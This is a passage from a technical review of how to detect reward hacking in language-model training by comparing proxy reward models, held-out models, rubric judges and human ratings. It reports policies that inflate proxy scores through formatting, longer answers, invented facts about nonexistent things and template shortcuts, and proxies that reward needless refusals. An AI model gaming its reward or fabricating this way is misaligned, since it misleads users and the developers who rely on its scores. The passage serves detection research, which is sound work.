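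Splitting the data protects against odd choices by labellers in one half, which a policy can exploit on the first model but not on the second. It doesn't protect against errors from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a language model learns from a large amount of general text. Both of Bai and colleagues' reward models were built from language models pretrained on the same text. Eisenstein and colleagues suspected that this made the two models too similar, and that the gap therefore understated the amount of reward hacking.

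To separate the two sources, they pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five runs differed only in the random seed, which set the initial parameters and determined which part of a large web corpus the model saw. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model into a reward model five times, again changing only the seed. This produced 25 reward models at each size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and judging whether a summary is faithful to its source.

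The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary held-out data. At 3 billion parameters, their average accuracy was 71.4% on Reddit summaries, 69.2% on helpfulness and 91.3% on faithfulness. The standard deviation across the 25 was between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points on every task and at every size.

The models differed much more on the responses that optimisation selects. Eisenstein and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 summaries or 32 assistant responses, then scored its picks with the other models. The model that did the picking gave them the highest scores, as it must when some of its score is noise, so the useful comparison is among the other models. Those that shared the picker's pretraining run scored its picks higher than those from different runs did, and this difference persisted at 3 billion parameters. Since all the models were trained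 on the same preference data, the higher scores must come from errors that the shared pretraining produced.

When two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of the same 16 responses, they made different choices more than half the time. Two models choosing at random would differ 94% of the time, so these two did agree much more often than chance. Best-of-n policies therefore depend heavily on a random seed that has no visible effect on accuracy.

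Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 770-million-parameter policy to summarise Reddit posts. Every 2,000 steps, they measured the average rank correlation between pairs of reward models on the policy's latest summaries. The correlation fell as training went on, and fell furthest when the KL penalty was weak. Throughout training, it was lower for pairs from different pretraining runs than for pairs from the same run.

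The correlation can also fall because the policy's responses have become more alike, which the curves can help to rule out. Suppose each model's score is true quality plus an independent error. The expected correlation within a prompt is then V/(V + E), where V is the variance of true quality among the responses and E is the variance of each model's error. If V and E are equal, the correlation is 0.5. If training makes the responses more alike, so that V drops to a quarter of that value, the correlation falls to 0.2 even though the models' errors are no larger. Reinforcement learning often narrows the range of responses, so a lower ρ is best read together with the average scores.

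Those scores also depended on the evaluator. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated the trained policies with a larger T5 reward model, trained on the same preference data as the proxies, and with PaLM 2, a general language model prompted to choose between two responses. The larger T5 model's scores sometimes fell while the policy's training reward kept improving. PaLM 2's judgments showed this decline more often. The researchers conclude that an evaluator trained on the same data as the proxy can overestimate the policy's quality. A held-out reward model should therefore come from a different pretraining run and, where possible, be trained on different preference data.

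### How much of the gain is real

The curves can be reduced to one number. Wang and colleagues treat the policy as a firm and the proxy as its regulator, and use the economists' word "rent" for reward that the firm extracts without producing anything of value. Their rent is the proxy gap, measured against the gold score. To see how much of an improvement consists of rent, they compute a capture index:

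capture index = 1 − (gain in gold score / gain in proxy score).

If the proxy's score rises by two standard deviations and the gold score by one, the index is 0.5. An index of 0 means that the whole gain carried over, 1 means that none of it did, and anything above 1 means that the gold score fell. The index becomes erratic when the proxy's gain is small, so the researchers compute it only after the proxy has gained at least 0.25 standard deviations.

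Their experiment is a modern version of Gao and colleagues' design. The policies and proxies came from three families of small open models: Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 with about 1 billion each. The gold score is the average of the z-scores from two 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. These two gold models also labelled the preference pairs used to train all the proxies. Two judges from an unrelated family, Google's Gemma 4, agreed with the gold score on about 86% of 444 test pairs, while the two gold models agreed with each other on 91.4%.

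Wang and colleagues also matched the accuracy of the two proxies, since a difference would have confounded the results. With equal amounts of data, the Qwen proxy was right on 86.6% of held-out pairs and the Llama proxy on 79.7%. They retrained the Qwen proxy on only 3,000 pairs, and ran reinforcement learning with a Qwen proxy and a Llama proxy that were both right 79.8% of the time. They trained a Qwen policy and a Llama policy against both proxies, three times with different seeds. Every ten steps, each policy answered the same 500 prompts, and all the reward models scored the answers.

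After 600 steps, the capture index was 0.41 for the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen proxy and 0.43 for the one trained against the Llama proxy. For the Llama policies, it was 0.61 and 0.66. This means that 41% to 66% of the gain on the proxy was not matched by a gain in the gold score. The index varied more with the policy than with the proxy.

In the first run of the Qwen policy against the Qwen proxy, the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. This rise is much better evidence of exploitation than the final value. Z-scores based on a standard deviation pooled over prompts can push the index above zero by themselves, but that effect would be present from the start.

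True quality hardly fell in these runs. In that first run, the gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, and across the main runs it fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations from peak to end. Nearly all the proxy's later gain was rent, but a developer waiting for the held-out score to drop would have seen nothing wrong. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. In an exploratory run with a fifth of the usual penalty, the loss was 0.067 standard deviations, compared with at most 0.007 under penalties stronger than usual.

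### Different exploits from equally accurate proxies

A gap between two curves doesn't show how the policy is widening it, so Wang and colleagues wrote eight automatic edits, each of which removes one feature from a response and leaves the rest unchanged. One removes formatting, another removes disclaimers, and a third removes lists of external resources. They scored each response before and after the edit. If removing the formatting lowers the proxy's score by more than the gold score, formatting contributed to the gap.

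For the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen proxy, formatting accounted for 35% of the added rent. Under the Llama proxy, it accounted for at most 4%, and lists of resources contributed about 5%. Best-of-n with the same models produced no rent from formatting, since it can only choose among responses that the starting policy already generates. Responses from the Qwen policy trained against the Llama proxy also grew from 218 to 847 tokens. The researchers associate 30% of that policy's added rent with this growth, though the estimate is correlational and overlaps with the effect of formatting. The eight edits together explained only 6% to 30% of the added rent, so most of it had sources other than these surface features.

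The researchers found part of the remainder when they tested the policies' honesty. They wrote 300 questions about studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies that do not exist, where the honest answer is that the policy cannot verify them. They also asked 300 ordinary factual questions. A Gemma 4 judge labelled the answers, and a manual check of 50 labels found one borderline error.

| Policy | Proxy | Invents details about things that do not exist | Leaves factual questions unanswered | Answers factual questions correctly |
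|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none (starting policy) | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | none (starting policy) | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% | 2% |

Policies trained against the Qwen proxy answered nearly everything and fabricated where they had no facts. The starting policies already fabricated most of the time, so this training increased fabrication only somewhat. Training against the Llama proxy changed behaviour far more. These policies fabricated much less and typically deflected by explaining how the user could look the answer up, but they also stopped answering questions that they had previously answered correctly.

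The proxies' scores explain the difference. On the starting policies' answers, the Qwen proxy scored answers with invented details 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations higher than answers that admitted uncertainty. On the Qwen policy's answers, the Llama proxy did not favour invented details, and after training it scored deflections about half a standard deviation higher than fabrications. Neither proxy could check facts, and both were right equally often on held-out pairs, but their errors led policies in opposite directions.

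A second reward model is most useful in this situation. A policy that gains reward by fabricating on the Qwen proxy should gain little from it on the Llama proxy, and reading the responses on which the two disagree would soon reveal the fabrication. But a policy optimised against the Llama proxy ends up answering 2% of factual questions correctly, so that proxy's lower score for fabrication is not a sign that it is the more truthful model.

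### Rubrics and panels of judges

The same test works when the score comes from a general language model applying a rubric. A rubric lists weighted criteria for one prompt, such as "recommends seeing a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days". The language model, called the judge, marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In two 2026 studies, both involving Scale AI, researchers trained policies on medical and scientific rubrics with a cheap judge and checked the results with stronger ones.

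In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three held-out judges from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy twice in each of two fields, medicine and science, once with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. On the starting policy's responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with it on 92.1% in both fields.

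Because a rubric is a list of separate judgements, the researchers could follow the gains one criterion at a time. Every 25 training iterations, they identified the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the last check. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel judges reject. If the training judge newly marks criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 5 as met, and only the last is rejected by all three panel judges, the rate is 5/10, or 50%.

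| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | between 15% and 21%, no upward trend | between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

Requiring all three judges to reject a criterion makes the measure conservative. If each judge wrongly rejected one criterion in ten, and their mistakes were independent, all three would wrongly reject the same criterion only once in a thousand cases. Their mistakes are surely not independent, but one judge's error alone still can't create an apparent exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the panel as a stronger reference, not ground truth. Its members matched human graders about as well as human graders match one another on similar tasks.

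The exploitation rate could also rise because a policy has fewer real improvements left to make late in training, so a growing share of new credits may come from borderline criteria that a weak judge scores inconsistently. Two other results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The rate had no upward trend in the runs with GPT-OSS-120B, although those policies also had fewer improvements left to make. And on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. Larger policies did not avoid the problem. With policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate under GPT-4o-mini again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

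Running three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues tested a cheaper signal that needs no judge. They gave the policy the rubric, had it write responses, and measured how much less probable those responses were under the same policy without the rubric. The smaller this difference, the more the policy already writes as it would with the rubric. Within each run, the signal correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it. The training judge's score peaked at or next to the last checkpoint in every run. The evidence comes from four runs with a single size of policy, but the method could help a developer decide when to run the panel.

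All the judges in these comparisons use the same rubric, so their agreement is no evidence about qualities the rubric leaves out. A later section covers shared errors of this kind.

### A fixed gap and a growing one

The other rubric study, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), used two judges. It trained Qwen3 policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the proxy judge. The gold judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. Every 20 steps, both judges graded the policy's answers to questions from outside the training data. For the medical policies, these questions came from HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 prompts with rubrics written by physicians.

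With the 8-billion-parameter medical policy, the two scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then declined while the proxy score kept rising, to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. In science the fall was steeper, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600. The reward on the training rubrics meanwhile averaged 98.0% in medicine and 94.8% in science over the last 200 steps, so the developer's usual chart would have looked excellent. (The paper's remedy, ignoring a random part of each rubric at every step, reduced the fall in science from 21.5 to 16.4 points.)

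A gap of 29 points might mean only that GPT-4o-mini scores generously. Yang and colleagues therefore look at how the gap changes and never interpret its size. If the proxy's average score at step t is u(t) + b₁ and the gold judge's is u(t) + b₂, where u(t) is the policy's true quality and b₁ and b₂ are fixed biases, then the gap is b₁ − b₂ at every step. If the gap widens, at least one judge's error must be changing as the policy changes.

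Wang and colleagues found that reward models scored responses from a policy of their own family 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations higher before any selection, and that this bias barely changed as n grew to 256 under best-of-n. Such a fixed bias would matter when comparing two policies on one reward model, but it would not produce a false alarm in a carry-over test, which follows one policy over time. The same study found that both proxies scored answers about equally whether or not they adopted a wrong suggestion from the user, while the gold score was much lower for those that did. Since the proxies gave no extra reward for following the suggestion, training left the habit almost unchanged. An error in the proxy widens the gap between proxy and gold scores only if the policy can raise its proxy score by producing the wrongly scored behaviour more often.

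The argument from fixed bias assumes that a real improvement raises both judges' scores by the same amount. If the proxy's score rises by two points for every point on the gold judge, the gap also widens when responses really improve. A widening gap is therefore only weak evidence of hacking while both scores are rising. A gold score that flattens or falls while the proxy's rises is much stronger evidence, because a difference in scale cannot produce that pattern.

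Yang and colleagues acknowledge the second limit, that the gold judge's error may also change with the policy. If Claude Sonnet, the gold judge, penalised long answers and the policy's answers grew longer, the gold curve would fall even if the answers were getting better. They also looked at which criteria the proxy wrongly credited and how the policy's writing changed, and both pointed to template-like shortcuts. A second gold judge with different biases would have been another check, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' panel.

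### ArmoRM and Beaver as held-out models

Many researchers use downloaded reward models more simply, to compare policies after training. *Negating Negatives*, by Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), introduces D2O, a training method that learns from harmful examples without needing good ones. The researchers compared it with ten other methods and with the untrained policy, a 7-billion-parameter model called Alpaca, on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. They scored the same outputs with ArmoRM, both Beaver models and a 304-million-parameter reward model built on DeBERTa, none of which had supplied the reward in training.

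Ranking the twelve policies by each model's published average, with the sign of the Beaver cost reversed so that less harm ranks higher, gives these correlations:

| Pair of reward models | Spearman's ρ over 12 policies |
|---|---|
| Beaver cost and DeBERTa | 0.92 |
| ArmoRM and DeBERTa | 0.77 |
| ArmoRM and Beaver cost | 0.56 |
| ArmoRM and Beaver reward | −0.08 |
| DeBERTa and Beaver reward | −0.28 |
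| Beaver cost and Beaver reward | −0.52 |

ArmoRM, DeBERTa and the Beaver cost model ranked the methods in broadly similar ways, but the Beaver reward model ranked them differently. With only twelve policies, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation stronger than about 0.59 in either direction 5% of the time, so the 0.56 correlation between ArmoRM and the Beaver cost model is at best weak evidence that the two agree.

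Much of the disagreement is probably because the reward models measure different things. Many of the prompts invite harmful answers, and a policy that learns to refuse them will usually score better on harm and worse on helpfulness. D2O ranked first on the Beaver cost, which measures harm, and its gain carried over to two general reward models, DeBERTa (first) and ArmoRM (third). But it ranked only ninth on the Beaver reward, which measures helpfulness, and scored below the untrained policy there.

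The Beaver reward alone would have given a misleading picture of SimPO, another method in the comparison. SimPO averaged −2.98 on that reward, while every other policy averaged between −10.43 and −13.53. The other three reward models ranked it seventh or eighth of the twelve, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to the untrained policy's only 28.7% of the time. A lead this large on only one reward model is a good reason to read the responses.

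Duan and colleagues also report a gain that carried over to all four models. They trained Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter policy, with D2O, and then again with better positive examples that GPT-4o had helped to select. With the better examples, the Beaver cost fell slightly, from −15.13 to −15.35, and the Beaver reward rose from −2.16 to 0.78. DeBERTa's score rose from −0.38 to −0.07 and ArmoRM's from 2.53 to 2.67. This agreement is encouraging, but the four models are not independent of one another. The policies learned from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset behind the Beaver models, and Duan and colleagues list Beaver data among DeBERTa's training sources. ArmoRM's safety attribute comes from labels by the group that made PKU-SafeRLHF.

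A study can use several reward models without testing whether a gain on one carries over to the others. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested whether choosing informative pairs of responses for a judge to label works better than choosing pairs at random, and found little difference. They trained policies of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with judges that included the DeBERTa model, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and Beaver-7B. Each reward model scored only the policies trained on its own labels, so the results can't establish whether the three would have ranked the same policies alike.

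That study used accuracy on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning as its held-out measure. Policies trained with DeBERTa often beat their starting point in more than 90% of comparisons scored by DeBERTa, but lost over ten percentage points on the benchmarks. One policy trained with Skywork won only 50% to 60% of comparisons, but Oh and colleagues found a milder trade-off between win rate and benchmark accuracy with Skywork. A developer who chose between the two reward models by win rate would have picked DeBERTa, the wrong one. Such benchmarks can reveal that a policy has collapsed, but they would miss one that had only learned to produce flattering responses.

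Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) found a similar reversal when they compared proxies directly. In *Elephant in the Room*, they trained Alpaca-7B with PPO against four reward models of about 7 billion parameters each, using the same settings every time. They had people compare each policy's responses with the preferred responses in a cleaned version of Anthropic's preference data. They also scored the policies with Starling-34B, a larger reward model that had matched human scores reasonably well in an earlier check.

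| Proxy used in training | Proxy's accuracy on the cleaned test set | Score from Starling-34B | Human verdict: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46.3% | −8.5 | 51 / 24 / 25 |
| Ziya-7B | 70.2% | −8.2 | 58 / 20 / 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.0% | −7.7 | 80 / 12 / 8 |
| Starling-7B | 78.2% | −7.5 | 80 / 18 / 2 |

Of the four reward models, Beaver-7B gave the highest average reward during training but produced the worst policy, while Starling-7B gave the lowest and produced the best. Human judges and a separate comparison by GPT-4 also ranked Beaver-7B's policy last and Starling-7B's first or tied for first, so the result doesn't rest only on Starling-34B, which might favour a policy trained with its smaller relative.

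The high reward on Beaver is not in itself a sign of hacking. Liu and colleagues warn that rewards from different models are not comparable during training, because their units and zero points are arbitrary, as described earlier. The accuracy figures suggest a simpler explanation for the poor result. Beaver-7B chose the better response only 25.4% of the time on the helpfulness part of the test set, far below the 50% expected by chance, but 61.8% of the time on the harmlessness part. A model that measured harmlessness, and so favoured cautious answers over useful ones, would produce this pattern. Scoring a few hundred labelled pairs before training would have revealed the mismatch.

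## Disagreements that are not reward hacking

Two reward models can disagree about a response that exploits neither of them. They may measure different qualities, or one may be inaccurate on the task. They may also have been trained on the preferences of people who disagree with each other. Even models that are equally accurate at picking the better answer can give high scores to different kinds of response. These disagreements exist before any optimisation, and training a policy against one of the models can enlarge them, so a widening gap is not enough to establish reward hacking.

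### Models that measure different things

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark RewardBench, whose safety section has 740 pairs of responses. In 490 of them, the prompt asks for something harmful, and the better response refuses or otherwise stays harmless. In the other 250, the prompt sounds harmful but isn't, such as a question about killing a frozen computer program, and the better response answers it. The table gives the share of pairs on which each reward model chose the better response.

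| Type of pair | Pairs | Beaver reward | Beaver cost | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 100 | 3.0% | 99.0% | 93.0% |
| Offensive requests | 100 | 28.0% | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Requests to refuse, from the XSTest dataset | 154 | 15.6% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Requests to refuse, from the Do Not Answer dataset | 136 | 19.1% | 76.5% | 79.4% |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming | 250 | 78.8% | 35.2% | 87.2% |
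| Published average | 740 | 29.4% | 81.8% | 92.2% |

(Counting all 740 pairs equally gives the Beaver reward model about 38% and the cost model about 74%, so the published averages must use other weights. The contrast between the two models remains.)

The Beaver reward model chose the better response to only 3 of 100 dangerous requests, whereas guessing would be right about half the time. It consistently prefers the response that does what the user asked, as Dai and colleagues trained it to. The cost model favours the refusal, even when the request is harmless. The two models must therefore disagree on at least 96 of the 100 dangerous requests, although both are working as intended.

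Suppose a developer uses ArmoRM to train a policy that should refuse dangerous requests, and holds out the Beaver reward model for comparison. The two models' reward curves will tend to separate just as they would under reward hacking, even though the policy is learning what the developer wanted.

### A held-out model that is simply worse

The Beaver reward model also does badly on tasks unrelated to safety. RewardBench includes pairs of programs, one correct and one with a bug, in six programming languages. Beaver's accuracy on them was between 54% and 67%, and ArmoRM's was between 92% and 98%. On 447 mathematics problems, Beaver chose the correct solution in only 8.7% of cases, compared with 98.7% for ArmoRM. In those pairs, a human wrote the correct solution and a language model wrote the wrong one, so Beaver may have been responding to the language model's style.

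When ArmoRM and Beaver disagree about an ordinary Python program, ArmoRM is very likely to be right. ArmoRM was wrong on 3.7% of the Python pairs and Beaver on 36.6%. Exactly one model is wrong in each disagreement, so ArmoRM's share of correct answers is lowest if the two models never make a mistake on the same pair. In that case, ArmoRM is right in 36.6 of every 40.3 disagreements, or 91%.

That figure applies to test pairs that nobody has optimised. If a policy has trained against ArmoRM, its responses will include more of the rare cases that ArmoRM scores wrongly, and Beaver may score those correctly. A developer therefore can't dismiss a held-out model's disagreement just because the proxy has the better test score.

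Software faults sometimes make a reward model look weak. The DeBERTa reward model, which Duan and colleagues used as a held-out model, was right on 100% of the Python pairs and 0.6% of the C++ pairs. The task is the same in both languages, so a scoring fault, possibly the batch effects described earlier, is a more likely explanation than anything the model learned about C++.

Overall accuracy is also an imperfect guide to which reward model is better for training. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, after reversing a different share of the preference labels for each one. They optimised a policy of the same size against each reward model. They then let each model in turn play the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing they computed

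(gold gain from optimising the proxy) / (gold gain from optimising the gold model itself).

A value of 1 means that using the proxy lost nothing. The rank correlation between the proxy's accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. More accurate proxies usually produced better policies, but proxies of similar accuracy could produce quite different ones.

Wen and colleagues also varied the test pairs. For reinforcement learning, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the better response in each pair ranked near the top and the worse one near the middle. For best-of-n, the most useful pairs matched a middling response with a poor one. A developer who suspects that a held-out model is too weak should therefore test it on pairs of about the same quality as the disputed responses, because a model that can tell a good answer from a terrible one may still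 be unable to rank two good ones.

### People who disagree

For many prompts, no single response is best. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) studied open-ended requests such as "Write a metaphor about time". One person may prefer time as a river and another time as a weaver. Two reward models, each trained on one of these people's preferences, would disagree too, and neither would be mistaken.

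Preference datasets usually have only a few labels per item, too few to tell whether people really disagree or a labeller was careless. Jiang and colleagues took 15 responses to each of 50 prompts and had 25 people rate every response from 1 to 5, which gave 18,750 ratings. They also collected 12,500 judgements of pairs. They then measured how well the scores of 56 language models, six leading reward models and four prompted judges correlated with the average human rating.

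The correlations dropped when the researchers kept only responses of similar average quality, and also when they kept only the responses people disagreed about most. They measured disagreement by the entropy of the ratings, which is zero if everyone gives the same rating and highest if all five ratings are equally common. Pairwise comparisons gave the same result.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models are poorly calibrated for divisive responses, but part of the drop in correlation would occur even if the models' errors were no larger than usual. A correlation falls when the responses are more alike in quality. Divisive responses have average ratings bunched near the middle of the scale, because a response can average close to 1 or 5 only if people nearly agree about it.

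The study compared models with people and did not measure how often reward models disagree with one another, but it gives a reason to expect that they will. If people are evenly split over two responses, the ideal Bradley-Terry scores are equal, and a tiny error decides which response a model ranks higher. Two excellent reward models with independent errors would disagree on about half of these pairs. The score differences should be small, though, so a developer can discount reversals in which both models score the two responses almost equally. Large score differences on a divisive prompt need another explanation, such as the two models being trained on the preferences of groups with different tastes.

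### Strong models with different preferences

A reward model may consistently favour one response over another even when neither is better. Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared five strong reward models on WinoGender, a set of sentences about people in various occupations. Each model scored two versions of each sentence that differed only in the pronoun's gender. Neither version is more correct, so a model without a gender preference should score each one higher about half the time.

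| Reward model | RewardBench | Accuracy on a separate set of safety pairs | Sentences where the female version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-70B | 95.0 | 88.3% | 112 of 240 (47%) |
| Skywork-8B | 92.8 | 92.2% | 64 of 240 (27%) |
| ArmoRM-8B | 90.5 | 84.8% | 122 of 240 (51%) |
| InternLM2-7B | 87.6 | 87.9% | 145 of 240 (60%) |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 83.2 | 84.0% | 155 of 240 (65%) |

(The researchers recomputed the RewardBench scores with their own weighting, which is why ArmoRM's differs from the 89.0 given earlier.)

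Skywork tended to prefer the male version and Eurus the female one. The two models must disagree about at least 91 of the 240 sentences, or 38%. No policy wrote the sentences, so reward hacking can't explain the disagreement. Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that gender preference depends largely on the individual training run. In their study, accuracy did not predict the size of the gender preference on WinoGender, which had a correlation of −0.09 with benchmark score across the 24 models with published RewardBench results.

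The wording of the prompt also affects these preferences. Adding an explicit instruction to complete the text changed between 9% and 32% of the individual choices, depending on the model. Skywork's share of female versions rose from 27% to 39%. The effect was larger in another test, where the models chose between a stereotyped sentence that fitted the context and an irrelevant one. InternLM2 chose the irrelevant sentence 56% of the time, while the other four chose the stereotyped one in 87% to 95% of pairs. With the explicit instruction, InternLM2 chose the irrelevant sentence about 13% of the time, and most of the disagreement disappeared. Rescoring disputed responses under a second prompt format is an easy way to find disagreements of this kind.

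A difference in taste can still turn into reward hacking. For instance, a policy trained against Skywork might learn to call every unnamed doctor "he" because this earns more reward.

Disagreement can even be a sign that one model has avoided a fault. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) builds a reward from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. The researchers divided the constitution into 329 criteria and used 89 in their experiments. A language model scored each response on every criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores. The researchers fitted the weights to rankings made by the model they were about to train (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B or GPT-OSS 20B).

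On prompts that set helpfulness against harm, rankings from the Gemma and Qwen versions agreed with those from ordinary neural reward models about as often as the neural models agreed with one another. The GPT-OSS version agreed less, and agreement was lower on the other sets of prompts.

Lower agreement doesn't make the rubric reward worse. In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues trained reward models on preference labels with a deliberate gender bias. The ordinary reward models largely reproduced the bias, while the rubric rewards passed much less of it to the trained policy. A rubric reward that agreed more closely with the ordinary models would have been more biased.

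### Telling the causes apart

A developer can narrow down the cause of a gap by replacing the held-out model with a better-suited one and asking people about the disputed responses. The table lists the results to expect if the gap has a single cause. It is based on the reasoning above and has not been tested as a procedure.

| Cause of the gap | With a better-suited held-out model | People judging the disputed responses |
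|---|---|---|
| Different objectives | the gap mostly closes | depends on which quality they are asked about |
| Weak held-out model | the gap mostly closes | side with the proxy |
| Divided opinion | the gap may remain or reverse | split on individual responses |
| Different tastes | the gap may remain or reverse | often see no difference in quality |
| Reward hacking | the gap remains, unless the new model shares the error | side with the held-out model |

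The developer can start with the scores they already have. If the starting policy's responses are the reference set for the z-scores, their average gap is zero, so the developer has to look at particular kinds of response. In an invented example, 10% of the starting policy's responses are refusals, with an average proxy gap of 1.8, and the rest have an average gap of −0.2. The overall average is 0.1 × 1.8 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0. After training, 40% of the responses are refusals. If the average gap for each kind of response stays the same, the overall average rises to 0.4 × 1.8 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.6.

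The whole increase in the gap here comes from the policy refusing more often, because the two models score refusals just as they did before. This narrows the developer's question to whether the extra refusals are appropriate. If they are, the gap reflects a difference in objectives. If the policy refuses harmless requests because the proxy scores refusals too highly, it is reward hacking. An increase in the gap within one kind of response would instead suggest that the policy is doing something new, and those responses would be worth reading first.

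The next step is to score the same responses with a held-out model trained for the same purpose as the proxy. For the policy that learned to refuse, the Beaver cost model would be a better choice than the Beaver reward model, although it would miss excessive refusals because its accuracy is 35.2% on harmless requests that sound alarming. The held-out model should also be accurate on the task in question. A developer with several models to choose from should change either the objective or the accuracy, because changing both at once makes it impossible to tell which caused the original gap. However, a held-out model that is too similar to the proxy may make the same mistakes.

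If the gap remains, someone has to judge the responses without relying on either model. For code, the developer can run tests, and for many mathematics problems the final answer can be checked exactly. For other responses, people need to compare them without knowing which model preferred which. Suppose they judge 100 disputed pairs and side with the held-out model in 70. The 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points, so the result is clearly different from an even split and suggests that the proxy is wrong about most of these pairs. To call it reward hacking, the developer also needs evidence that the policy makes more of these errors than it did before training.

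An even split is harder to interpret. People may be divided over every pair, or they may agree about each one and side with the proxy in half of them. Telling these apart requires several judgements of each pair. Jiang and colleagues measured division over a pair as

1 − (votes for the more popular response + half the ties) / all votes.

With 25 people and no ties, the less popular response gets a 0.48 share in a 13 to 12 vote and 0.04 in a 24 to 1 vote. Pairs near 0.5 are matters of taste, at least for the people asked, and the developer can set them aside. A response that the proxy wrongly scored highly can also fool people. A labeller who has a minute to read an answer may not notice that it cites a study that doesn't exist, so labellers need time and a search engine to check factual claims.

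### Editing one feature at a time

Human judgements show which model is right about a response, but not what in the response caused the disagreement. A developer can find the cause by editing one feature at a time. WinoGender does this with pronouns, and Wang and colleagues did it with the eight automatic edits described in the previous section.

To decide which features to remove, the researchers looked for pairs of responses to the same prompt that had nearly equal gold scores but very different proxy scores. A judge model described how the responses in 228 such pairs differed, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into 25 categories. Five features appeared mainly in the response that the proxy overrated: structured formatting, bulleted key points, concluding summaries, lists of external resources and disclaimers. The eight edits remove these, along with repeated sentences, restatements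 of the prompt, stock phrases and self-praise.

For each edit, the effect on a response is

proxy gap of the original − proxy gap of the edited version.

Dividing the feature's average effect by the average growth in the gap since training began gives the share of that growth the feature accounts for. Suppose a response scores 2.0 on the proxy and 1.0 on the gold model, and 1.5 and 0.9 without its formatting. Removing the formatting reduces the gap from 1.0 to 0.6, so the effect is 0.4. If the average effect is also 0.4 and the gap has grown by 0.8 on average, formatting accounts for half of the growth.

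In the previous section, formatting's share was 35% for the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen proxy. It was 8% for the Llama policy trained against the same proxy, so a developer has to repeat the test for each policy. The Qwen policy's share was still −20% at step 100, so it came to exploit formatting during training.

A negative share means that removing the feature widens the gap. Concluding summaries had negative shares in most runs because the gold model rewarded them more than the proxy did. Without the edits, a developer reading the policy's responses might have blamed the summaries for the gap, since they had looked suspicious in the earlier pairs.

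An edit can't show which model is right about a feature. Wang and colleagues treat the gold score as true quality, so they count anything the proxy rewards more than the gold model does as a proxy error. With two ordinary reward models, formatting might widen the gap because the proxy overrates it or because the held-out model fails to reward it for making an answer easier to read. The edit does make it easy to ask people which model is right, since they can compare the same answer with and without its formatting.

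The shares of the growth explained by single edits overlap, so they can't be added up. Together, the eight edits left at least 70% of the growth unexplained. The edits barely changed the length of the responses, so the researchers estimated the effect of length separately, from differences between runs with different random seeds. Length was associated with 14% to 30% of the growth, depending on the policy and proxy, and the edits and length together accounted for at most about half. Part of the rest came from the content of the answers, such as invented details, which no simple rule can delete without damaging the rest of the answer.

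## Errors that reward models share

A developer can investigate a disagreement between reward models by asking people about the response or by editing it. But if every model makes the same mistake, their scores agree and the developer has no reason to investigate. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the scores are correct when the models' errors are more closely correlated.

### Exploits that a whole ensemble rewarded

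Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against ensembles of five 770-million-parameter reward models, each from a different pretraining run, and against each member alone. They then looked by hand for changes in the policies' writing that went far beyond anything in the preference data. They found five, and averaging the reward models' scores prevented none of them.

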